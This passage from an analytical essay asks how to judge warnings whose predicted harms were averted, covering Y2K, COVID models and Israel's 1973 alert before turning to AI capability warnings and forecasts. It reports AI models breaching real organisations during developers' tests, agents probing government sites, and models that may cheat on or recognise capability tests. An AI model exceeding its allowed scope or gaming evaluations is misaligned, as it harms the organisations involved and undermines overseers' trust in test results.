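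But tests also showed that some of the fears were greatly exaggerated. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates and roughly three of those had a problem. The most frightening predictions concerned embedded chips, the processors inside equipment such as lifts and pumps, because replacing them would have meant scrapping the equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, the projected failure rate for these chips was 2 to 3 percent. According to the Senate committee, analysis of test results had cut that estimate by a factor of at least 2,000, to 0.001 percent, by the last quarter of 1999.

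The warners had also predicted trouble for those who didn't prepare. *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported in September 1999 that the same Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. Italy's official Y2K body had first met only that February, and the countries of Eastern Europe had done almost nothing. Many small firms hadn't prepared either. All of them got through the date change about as smoothly as those that had spent heavily. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted, and that for all but a few critical systems it would have been enough to repair things when they broke, an approach called "fix on failure".

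Defenders of the spending reply that Russia and Eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed, an argument made in The CFO's *Y2K aftermath*. They also argue that late starters caught up cheaply. According to Thomas, experts had expected the cost of repairs to rise above $4 per line of code by 1998, but better software tools cut it to a few pennies. By then, suppliers had also corrected their products for all their customers. And Italy did spend about $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States.

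That last comparison understates the gap because it covers only 1999, when the United States spent $34 billion by the same data, about a third of the Senate committee's total. Much of the rest was probably spent earlier, before Italy had properly begun. Quiggin also answers the other replies. Italy was a rich country full of computers, and if old software was the danger, the less advanced users should have suffered most. If a country could catch up in a few months with other people's tools, he asks, why didn't Australia do the same? Somebody had to pay to develop those tools, so the pioneers didn't necessarily waste their money, but his argument suggests that many others could have waited.

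Quiggin also thinks the answer was clear before 2000 arrived. The consultancy Gartner expected 35 percent of failures to occur during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in the following year, and the rest in 2000. There were no reports of critical systems failing in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero. That estimate is slightly too confident. If three critical failures were expected in 1999, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none, and 2000 should then bring five or six. Even that would be far from a general collapse, and Quiggin had suggested in a newspaper column in September 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble.

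Reports of failures are incomplete, because firms and governments had little reason to publicise them. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Some faults were hard to notice. Thomas describes a laboratory system in nine British hospitals that miscalculated women's ages from January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and the error was discovered only after a health visitor noticed an unusual number of affected babies. Waiting for a system to fail before fixing it works for a jammed ticket machine, but it is a bad policy when the failure is invisible or can't be undone.

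The defence is fair for critical systems in which tests found serious faults, and we can be highly confident of that. Even Quiggin accepts in *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, that such systems needed fixing. The defence is probably wrong for the spending as a whole. The warners predicted trouble for those who didn't prepare, that trouble didn't come, and the replies to this objection only partly explain why. Nobody can say what share of the money was wasted because, as Slate points out, no official or academic body later studied whether it was well spent.

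### The Imperial College projections of March 2020

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), with projections for Great Britain and the United States. With no controls and no change in people's behaviour, the team expected that 81 percent of people would catch the virus and that about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

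They also projected what would happen if governments acted. Isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s away from others would halve the deaths, but peak demand for intensive care would still be eight times what hospitals could provide. The team therefore preferred suppression, which meant reducing everyone's contacts until each infected person infected fewer than one other on average. Countries would have to keep this up, at least intermittently, until a vaccine arrived, which could take 18 months or more.

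Britain locked down a week later. By the end of June between 40,000 and 55,000 people there had died, depending on how one counts. The warning of 510,000 deaths assumed that neither the government nor the public would respond to the epidemic. That condition never held, though some critics still treated the figure as a failed prediction. Ferguson and colleagues had called the scenario unlikely and expected people to become more careful without any orders.

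That caution matters when assigning credit. Suppose an epidemic would kill 500,000 people if nobody changed anything, 200,000 if people only protected themselves, and 50,000 with a lockdown as well. Self-protection and the lockdown together would save 450,000 lives, but the lockdown would account for only 150,000 of them. A government that compared the final toll with the no-action scenario would credit its lockdown with three times as many lives as it saved.

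The best-known estimate of lives saved has this problem. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Ghani and colleagues (2020) calculated that measures such as lockdowns and school closures had prevented 3.1 million deaths in 11 countries by early May. Ferguson co-wrote the study, so he was helping to score the response to his own forecast. Governments had an interest in the answer too. According to *The coronavirus response*, a critical review of the models, the Belgian state used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

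Flaxman and colleagues used daily deaths to estimate the infections that had caused them weeks earlier, and from these the reproduction number R, the average number of people each case infects. They let R change only on the dates when governments introduced measures. If R really fell smoothly from 3 to 0.8 over two weeks as worried people stayed at home, the model would show the fall as steps, and each step would be counted as the effect of a government measure. They estimated the lives saved by policy by comparing the real epidemic with one in which those steps never happened, so the total would include deaths that people avoided through their own caution.

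The team disclosed this in the abstract of an earlier version, *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Flaxman et al., 2020), which states the assumption that R responds immediately to interventions and not to broader, gradual changes in behaviour. But the assumption affects the results. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* also used deaths but didn't tie changes in R to the dates of measures, and its results suggest that UK infections may have been falling before the full lockdown. It adds that the Flaxman model favours a few large changes in R over several small ones, which helps to explain why the model attributed nearly all of the fall in transmission to lockdown, with an estimated cut of 81 percent.

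A weaker criticism, made by Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) in a commentary on *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, is that R falls anyway as people catch the virus and become immune. But the original study estimated that at most 4 percent of the population of these countries had caught it by early May. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, that lowers an R of 3 only to about 2.9.

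Immunity could matter more if the people with the most contacts caught the virus first. *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, a paper opposed to lockdowns, reports that one model that allows for such differences in contact puts the deaths averted at 132,400, less than a twentieth of the Flaxman estimate. An estimate that low implies that the first wave would soon have ended on its own, which is hard to reconcile with the large second wave that hit most of these countries the following winter.

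Sweden is the usual example of a country that responded less. It never imposed a general lockdown, yet R fell there too, and fewer people died per head than in Britain that spring, though several times as many as in Norway, Denmark or Finland. Scaled to Sweden's ten million people, Britain's no-action projection implies about 80,000 deaths, whereas Sweden had between 5,000 and 6,000 by the summer. Sweden's experience is evidence against giving lockdowns all the credit, but it doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, because Swedes also changed their behaviour a great deal.

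Comparisons across countries are hard to interpret. *Are Lockdowns Effective in Managing Pandemics?* cites a collection of studies that found no connection between how strict a country's rules were and how it fared. But governments with the worst outbreaks had the most reason to impose strict rules, and this can hide a real benefit, as it can with deficit cuts.

Some evidence supports the warning without relying on any model of lockdowns. Hospitals in northern Italy were already overwhelmed when the projections came out. Ferguson and colleagues had also predicted that infections would rebound quickly if countries relaxed their measures. Infections in Europe did rebound, though it took months, longer than "quickly" suggests. By 2023 more than 1.1 million Americans had died of COVID-19 despite restrictions and vaccines, so a projection of 2.2 million deaths without either was not absurd.

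The response came too late to prevent a severe first wave but early enough to prevent most of the deaths in the no-action scenario. The Imperial model introduced the virus into each country at a rate that doubled every five days. If infections grow at that rate, waiting one more week multiplies them by 2.6.

The defence is therefore fair for the claim that the danger was real and that official and voluntary responses together prevented a great many deaths. We can be highly confident of this, but only moderately confident that lockdowns accounted for a large part of the deaths prevented, and the figure of 3.1 million is a poor guide to how many. The projections deserve less credit than the response as a whole. Italy had locked down a week before they appeared, and its government could see what was happening in its own hospitals.

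### Israel's alert of May 1973

In the spring of 1973, Israel received intelligence that Egypt would attack around the middle of May, and Egypt was moving forces and equipment towards the Suez Canal. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but David Elazar, the chief of staff, prepared for one. His preparations, often called a mobilisation, were mainly higher readiness, new units formed ahead of schedule and faster purchases of equipment, without a general call-up of reserves. No attack came, and Zeira appeared to have been right.

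Accounts of what Egypt intended still conflict. President Anwar Sadat wrote in his memoirs that he had no plan to attack in May and was deliberately provoking false alarms. Other accounts, including those of Egyptian commanders, list May among several dates Egypt seriously considered. Historians who accept this version usually attribute the delay to Syria's need for more time, the wait for Soviet weapons and an approaching summit between the American and Soviet leaders. So either there was no attack to avert in May, or Sadat postponed it for reasons that had little to do with Israel's alert.

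The Israeli response was early enough to deter an attack, and it may have been large enough. The signs of danger were real, but they don't show whether Egypt meant to attack, because it would have moved troops to the canal for a bluff too. We also can't observe what Egypt would have done if Israel had ignored the warning in May. In October Israel responded late and Egypt attacked, but Syria was also ready by then, so the attack may not have been due to the late response. The May warning named a date, which made it easy to check, but apparently nobody had said beforehand how to judge it if Egypt held back.

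In early October, Egypt and Syria massed their forces again, and Egypt described its own movements as an exercise. Israeli military intelligence still rated the probability of war as low on 5 October. Israel's leaders approved a large call-up only the next morning, a few hours before the attack, and more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war that followed. The May alert contributed to the delay because it had raised Zeira's standing and made another expensive alert harder to justify. Sadat's memoirs quote Moshe Dayan, Israel's defence minister, as saying that earlier costly alerts had led him to doubt the next one, though Sadat had a motive to favour that account. Another reason for the delay was military intelligence's theory that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel.

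The absence of war in May should not have changed anyone's estimate of the risk very much. Suppose Israeli officials thought it equally likely that signs like these precede war half the time or a tenth of the time. They would then put the risk at 30 percent. After one alarm without a war, the lower rate would have a 64 percent chance of being right, and the risk at the next alarm would be 24 percent, still high enough to justify a call-up. If the alert might have deterred Egypt, the estimate should have fallen by less. If Egypt had only postponed its attack, the quiet in May was no reason to lower the estimate.

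The alert probably didn't avert a war in May (moderate confidence), because the known reasons for waiting don't include it. Even so, the sceptics didn't necessarily deserve the credit they got. The warning was wrong about the date, but war came less than five months later. With a 24-month window, like the one used for currency crises, the warning would count as a hit.

### Conditions for accepting the defence

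These cases suggest five conditions.

1. **Someone acted in time, in a way that could have removed the danger.** Italy's limited preparations for 2000 can't explain the calm there unless other people's repairs protected it. Israel's alert was in time, but it could only have prevented a war that Egypt was otherwise about to start.
2. **Evidence of the danger exists apart from the warning itself.** Chrysler's locked plant and Italy's full hospitals qualify. Troop movements that would look the same in a bluff are much weaker evidence.
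3. **Those who responded less did worse, if they faced a similar danger.** Where no fair comparison exists, the defence needs stronger evidence on the other points. If a fair comparison goes against the warner, even a huge response can't rescue the claim.
4. **The warner said beforehand what would count as failure, including what would happen to those who did nothing.** An explanation that appears only after the unprepared have escaped deserves less weight than one published in advance.
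5. **The claim covers no more than the evidence does.** Faults in missiles and oil platforms don't justify checking every microwave oven, and lives saved by all precautions together don't measure what a lockdown achieved. A warner should also get credit only for the part of the response that the warning caused.

The first, second and fifth conditions are essential. Without the first, there was no response to credit. Without the second, any false alarm could be defended this way, and without the fifth, a small success could excuse a much larger failure. The third and fourth affect how confident a judge should be. A warner who meets neither may still be right, but has given others no way to check.

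Many cases will lack the evidence for a verdict either way. The scorer should then record the alarm as unresolved and count it as neither a hit nor a false alarm. The same rule must apply to the people who dismissed the warning, since the calm doesn't prove them right either. If Israel's leaders had scored the May alarm this way, they would have had less reason to trust Zeira in October.

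## What counts as a false alarm about AI capabilities

A warning about a dangerous AI system usually combines three claims. The ability claim is that the system can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks on its own, or soon will be able to. The release claim is that this ability would cause harm if the developer released the system without safeguards. The harm claim is that this harm will occur.

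Suppose a warning says that a model has a certain ability and that this ability will lead to harm. If the developer then adds safeguards that work, the prediction of harm turns out false. The usual scoring of financial alarms would count the whole warning as a false alarm, but the model still exists, so testers can check whether it has the ability. Such a check is rarely possible in finance. A government that devalues its currency after a warning removes the weakness the warning was about, so nobody can test whether the old exchange rate would have survived a speculative attack.

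The difference matters because a year without a disaster is weak evidence about a model's abilities. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, it would have a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster within a year without safeguards, and a 5 percent chance with them. After a year with safeguards and no disaster, the regulator should lower the 80 percent estimate only to 79 percent. Without safeguards, a year with no disaster would lower it to 67 percent. A direct test could provide stronger evidence. If a test detects the ability 90 percent of the time when it is present, and wrongly reports it 10 percent of the time when it is absent, a negative result would lower the estimate from 80 to 31 percent.

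The release claim is harder to check than the ability claim because it depends on what people would do with the model. To check it, researchers can give volunteers a model with its safeguards off, or watch what happens when another developer releases a similar model without safeguards.

| Warning | Response | Outcome so far | What can be scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019): people could misuse it to write fake news and abusive posts | OpenAI held back the larger versions for up to nine months | Little misuse found, then full release | All three claims, because the safeguard ended |
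| ChatGPT agent (2025): it might help a novice cause severe biological harm | Refusals and expert review of suspicious requests | No such harm publicly known | The ability claim, in trials with novices |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026): hackers could use it to attack computer systems | No general release, and a rush to fix software flaws | Strong results in outside tests, while criminals used other models | The ability claim, and part of the release claim |
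| GPT-6 Astra (2026): its cyber abilities are at a critical level | Full abilities for a few testers only | Too early to judge | The ability claim, by testers with full access |
| AI could take over AI research in 2027 unless developers slow down | Some pauses and a shelved model | Deadline not yet reached | The pace of progress now, and the date later if a rule covers pauses |

### The staged release of GPT-2

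GPT-2 is the only one of these cases in which the developer later removed the safeguard. OpenAI announced this text generator in February 2019 and at first released only the smallest version. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explains that it feared people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts. It released four sizes over nine months. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), some researchers disputed this staged release and others still recommend it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the purpose was to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

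When OpenAI published the two largest versions of GPT-2, it had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far". That evidence came from a period when the public had only smaller versions, so it couldn't show that the full model was safe. The period after anyone could download the full model is a better test. No large-scale misuse of GPT-2 is publicly known, so the fear of serious harm from the model looks like an ordinary false alarm. Nine months of preparation might have prevented such misuse, but nobody has shown that it did.

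The GPT-2 warning is a mild failure, because OpenAI warned only of "potential" misuse and gave no probability. Misuse of far stronger models years later doesn't count as this warning coming true, since GPT-2 could be harmless even if the fear was right about language models in general.

### Helping novices in the laboratory

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI has set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but treated it as High as a precaution. The safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging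 potentially unsafe requests for expert review (Fortune, 2025). The *GPT-5* system card gives OpenAI's next big model the same precautionary rating.

A single precautionary rating is almost impossible to prove wrong, because it means only that the developer couldn't rule the ability out. It may be sensible even when the ability is unlikely. If missing a real danger is 19 times as bad as adding an unnecessary safeguard, the threshold rule that Sarlin and von Schweinitz proposed for financial crises would justify an alarm at any probability above 5 percent. But outsiders could score a series of ratings if the developer published a probability with each one. If ten models each had a 20 percent chance of having the ability, and the chances were independent, the chance that none of them had it would be only 11 percent.

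The best public evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their laboratory tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests.

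Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This shows no benefit, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed one. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

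Whether that makes the High rating a false alarm depends on what "meaningfully" means, and Hong and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on a definition. If it means making success at least 1.2 times as likely, the models in the trial probably met the standard. If it means doubling the likelihood, a rough calculation from the interval puts the chance that they met it at about one in eight. If it means tripling the likelihood, they almost certainly didn't meet it.

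The trial is also only indirect evidence about the models OpenAI rated. The trial's list of models doesn't include ChatGPT agent, and volunteers had GPT-5 for only about the last dozen sessions. Volunteers also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, steps that would make the real task harder. All the models date from mid-2025, so the result can't refute a warning about the much stronger models of 2026. Hong and colleagues also advise against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

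The trial did provide a clean test of one set of forecasts, because no safeguard could change the outcome they predicted. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The AI group would then have had about 21 successes, but it had 4, so the forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. They may have been less wrong about the relative benefit, since they predicted a success rate 2.25 times as high with AI as with the internet alone, and the trial was too small to rule that out.

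### Breaking into computer systems

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, kept it from general release, and warned that hackers could use it and similar models to attack computer systems. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, soon checked whether the model had the claimed abilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level security puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

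The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but it couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Also, with only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

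In April the model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10. A success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may mean only that the testers allowed too little computing time or tested one version too early. The institute also underestimated the pace of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the newest models then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, though it isn't clear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

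Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, had called the alarm overblown as soon as Anthropic raised it, writing, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played." In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he objected that Anthropic had switched off a protection called sandboxing in its demonstration, which made the model's task easier than in real life. He added that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could already do a fair amount of the same work in simplified tests, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models.

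Marcus's objections don depend on the absence of attacks, so he wasn't treating prevented harm as hype. The institute's caveat about missing defenders supports his first point. His point about open-weight models concerns the release claim, because withholding one model prevents little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere.

The claim that the improvement was only incremental is weaker. Newport makes it in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, citing a cybersecurity benchmark on which Mythos scored 83.1 percent and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 66.6 percent. But those scores mean the failure rate roughly halved, and small gains compound in an attack with many steps. If each of 32 steps had an independent 95 percent chance of success, the whole attack would succeed 19 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent if each step had a 98 percent chance. In the institute's simulation,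 Mythos completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, but only Mythos ever reached the end.

The public learned in July 2026 that models had also broken into real organisations during their developers' tests. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case were acting on their own initiative. That may be right, but the claim about what models are able to do doesn't depend on it. These incidents partly answer the objection that the evidence came only from simulations. They also show that limiting who can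 use a model doesn't prevent harm during its developer's tests. A warning that mentioned only criminals would get no credit for these incidents.

Criminal attacks followed in the autumn. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that experts blame the new models. In The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*, a security start-up describes a hacking group that used AI agents against more than 400 Latin American financial targets. But Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* notes that the group didn't necessarily breach all of them and that nobody has independently verified the findings.

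According to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*, the group apparently didn't use Mythos. Its attacks support Anthropic's general warning about AI-assisted hacking, since the harm is happening, and they also support Marcus's point that criminals don't need the best model. In *Breaking news*, Marcus (2026) himself now describes AI agents attacking American banks, and he worries that hackers can manage with older models. But we can't tell from these attacks how much worse things would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April.

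A later release wouldn't settle it either. Tom's Hardware reports that security teams rushed to fix thousands of flaws that Mythos had found, so Mythos could do less damage today than it could have done in April. Yong (2026) likewise expects the new models to help both defenders and attackers find flaws faster, in *When machines attack*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements. Like a devaluation, the fixes remove part of the underlying weakness. The claim about what a release would do therefore has to refer to a date, and it can't be tested directly once defenders respond.

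In September, OpenAI went further than a precautionary rating and classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. If ordinary users cause no disaster with the restricted version, that will be almost no evidence about the unrestricted one. The testers can check the claim about the model's abilities, but others can score it only if the testers publish their findings.

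### Forecasts of dates when developers slow down

Pauses create a similar problem for forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes some of the best-known forecasts. One of its milestones is the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this milestone would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also called for a pause, which would leave the warning unresolved because its condition would not be met.

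The group hasn't always been clear about whether its forecasts allow for deliberate slowdowns. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the group's forecasts conditional on progress as fast as is technically feasible. It acknowledges that earlier documents had implied the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of the group had assumed the opposite. The older dates are therefore hard to score. If AI replaces the programmers in 2029 after a year's pause, a forecast of 2028 was right if it assumed no slowdowns and wrong if it allowed for them.

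Developers did slow down in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). It also dropped plans for GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become harder to monitor, according to ITPro's *AI risk decoded*.

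Taken literally, the condition "as fast as is technically feasible" is never met, because developers always hold something back. A forecaster who was wrong by years could then blame the error on any short pause. "No substantial deliberate slowdown" is a better condition, but someone still has to define "substantial."

One remedy is to extend a forecast's deadline by the time lost to a pause. If the deadline is the end of 2027 and the leading developers all stop for two months, the new deadline is the end of February 2028. Under this rule, a two-week pause can't excuse a forecast that is wrong by a year. The rule should count only pauses that slow the research the forecast is about. If one company stops while an equally advanced rival carries on, the milestone may arrive on time. Shelving a product may not delay the research if the company's researchers keep using the model.

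Unreleased models cause a further problem because outsiders may not know that a milestone has been reached. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Mythos, but he thinks the internal models make that argument untenable. A forecast therefore has to specify whether unreleased models count. It also needs evidence that others can check, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report.

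A scorer can also judge a forecast before its deadline by comparing the pace of progress with the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared measurable predictions in their scenario with what happened and found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75 percent. At 75 percent, a development that the scenario puts 12 months away takes 16 months. By August they estimated the pace at 70 to 90 percent of what they had predicted. A scorer can use this method to judge the forecast up to the day a pause begins, but it can't show whether progress would have sped up afterwards.

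The November update contains a clearer miss. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, their forecast wasn't alarming enough. But the model had given a much higher chance to a figure near the bottom of METR's range.

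The condition also makes it easy to forget how likely a slowdown is. The August update omits that probability on the grounds that the conditional forecast is more informative, but it could give both. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60 percent chance of the milestone in 2027 without a slowdown, a 10 percent chance with one, and a 30 percent chance that a slowdown happens. The overall chance is 45 percent, and a scorer can use that number whether or not developers slow down. It would also be easier to compare with the forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and adds that a pause would lengthen the timeline.

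The fairest way now to score forecasts already made is to judge the predicted pace up to each pause, extend the deadline only by documented delays, and leave the date unresolved if the whole industry pauses for a long time. If 2027 ends with only brief interruptions and no superhuman AI researcher, the November forecast will have been wrong.

### Hype, and credit for safeguards

Some critics treat the absence of harm as proof of hype. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, lists warnings about lost jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and writes that "none of that has come to pass". His targets include an Anthropic researcher's forecast of a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years. That forecast was only weeks old, and if the 10 percent was right, survival would still be the likely outcome after ten years.

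Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, draws on a longer record. He quotes a British prime minister who thought the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. These examples are good evidence against certainty about catastrophe, but weaker evidence that the danger was small, because governments spent decades trying to prevent a nuclear war. A list of extinction warnings is also biased, because nobody would survive to add one that came true.

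The opposite suspicion is that developers profit from alarm. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. Calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound powerful, and warnings can bring publicity that advertising can't. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes another theory, that companies call for a slower pace to cut their enormous investments.

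The evidence for these motives is mostly circumstantial. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay on the reaction to Mythos, quotes a commentator who noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in the three months before the announcement. The alarm can't have caused that earlier growth. Withholding a model, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, also costs money, at least in the short run, which counts against publicity as the motive. But a company's willingness to lose money shows only that it took the danger seriously or saw some other advantage, and it could still be mistaken about the danger.

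Credit for safeguards needs the same scrutiny. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT agent as industry-leading, partly because the company had rated it High without definitive evidence. Rewarding caution is reasonable, but a developer could earn the same praise if the danger didn't exist and the safeguards did nothing. *ChatGPT Agent*, an analysis of the same launch, complains that OpenAI's standard for High security controls is so vague that it is almost impossible for outsiders to disprove a claim to have met it. As with the financial and pandemic cases, "the warning worked" is a fair defence only if there is separate evidence of both the danger and the effect of the response.

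A developer's motives matter least where outsiders can run the test and most where the developer controls the evidence, such as evidence of whether its safeguards stopped anyone. The AI Security Institute's results for Mythos would be just as valid if Anthropic had wanted only publicity. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic, but even they depended on the company's cooperation, and Mother Jones reports that some critics have therefore questioned METR's ability to act as a check.

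### What a scorable warning would state

Recent warnings by prominent researchers include some of the details needed to score them. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), a Hungarian report on a Guardian interview, quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton as saying that an AI "Chernobyl" could come this year or next. His examples were a worldwide blackout caused by an AI attack and a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week. Both events are observable, and the deadline is the end of 2027. But he gave no probability, and he didn't say what to conclude if banks strengthen their defences and nothing happens.

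Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, spoke of "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows a government. "Reasonable" could mean 5 percent or 40 percent. He also gave a numerical forecast in his lectures that month, published as Christiano (2026) in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be about 50 percent if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. That forecast has no deadline, and its condition is already partly false.

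The following invented warning about cyberattacks fills these gaps.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The system | The most capable model at any of three named developers, released or not |
| The ability and its test | By 30 June 2027, with safeguards off, it completes a simulated attack on a network with active defenders in at least 5 of 10 attempts |
| The comparison | The best model that anyone can download completes none |
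| The harm and the period | Criminals who use the model cause at least $1 billion in losses within a year of its release |
| The condition | The developer releases it to everyone without cyber safeguards |
| The effect of a pause | The test deadline moves by one month for each month in which all three developers stop training |
| The probabilities | 70 percent for the ability, 40 percent for the harm without safeguards if the model has the ability, and 3 percent with the planned safeguards |
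| The judge | A named institute with full access, which publishes the result either way |

The test compares the model's help with what criminals can already get for free, because a model that offers only the same help adds little danger. It needs a named judge and a fixed procedure, since a developer could otherwise choose an easier or harder version afterwards. It also has to keep measuring the real ability even if models learn to do well on tests.

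Suppose the model passes, the developer releases it with the planned safeguards, and a year goes by without large losses. The ability claim was right, and the year counts slightly in favour of the 3 percent forecast. The 40 percent forecast stays unresolved unless someone releases a comparable model without safeguards while the same software flaws remain. If the model has not passed the test by the deadline, the warner was wrong about the ability, and safeguards cannot be the reason.

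## Whether AI capability tests keep their meaning once releases depend on them

A test can show whether a warning about a model was right even if safeguards prevent the harm, as long as it still measures the ability the warning was about. AI developers now use test results to decide whether to release a model and how tightly to restrict it. When banks' capital requirements came to depend on an indicator, banks had a reason to distort it, and AI tests face a similar risk.

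A test can lose its meaning by accident if its questions leak into models' training data. It can also lose its meaning if a developer trains a model to score well on it, or if the model recognises the test or cheats on it. Of these, only training for the score closely resembles Goodhart's original case, in which people change a measure because someone uses it for control.

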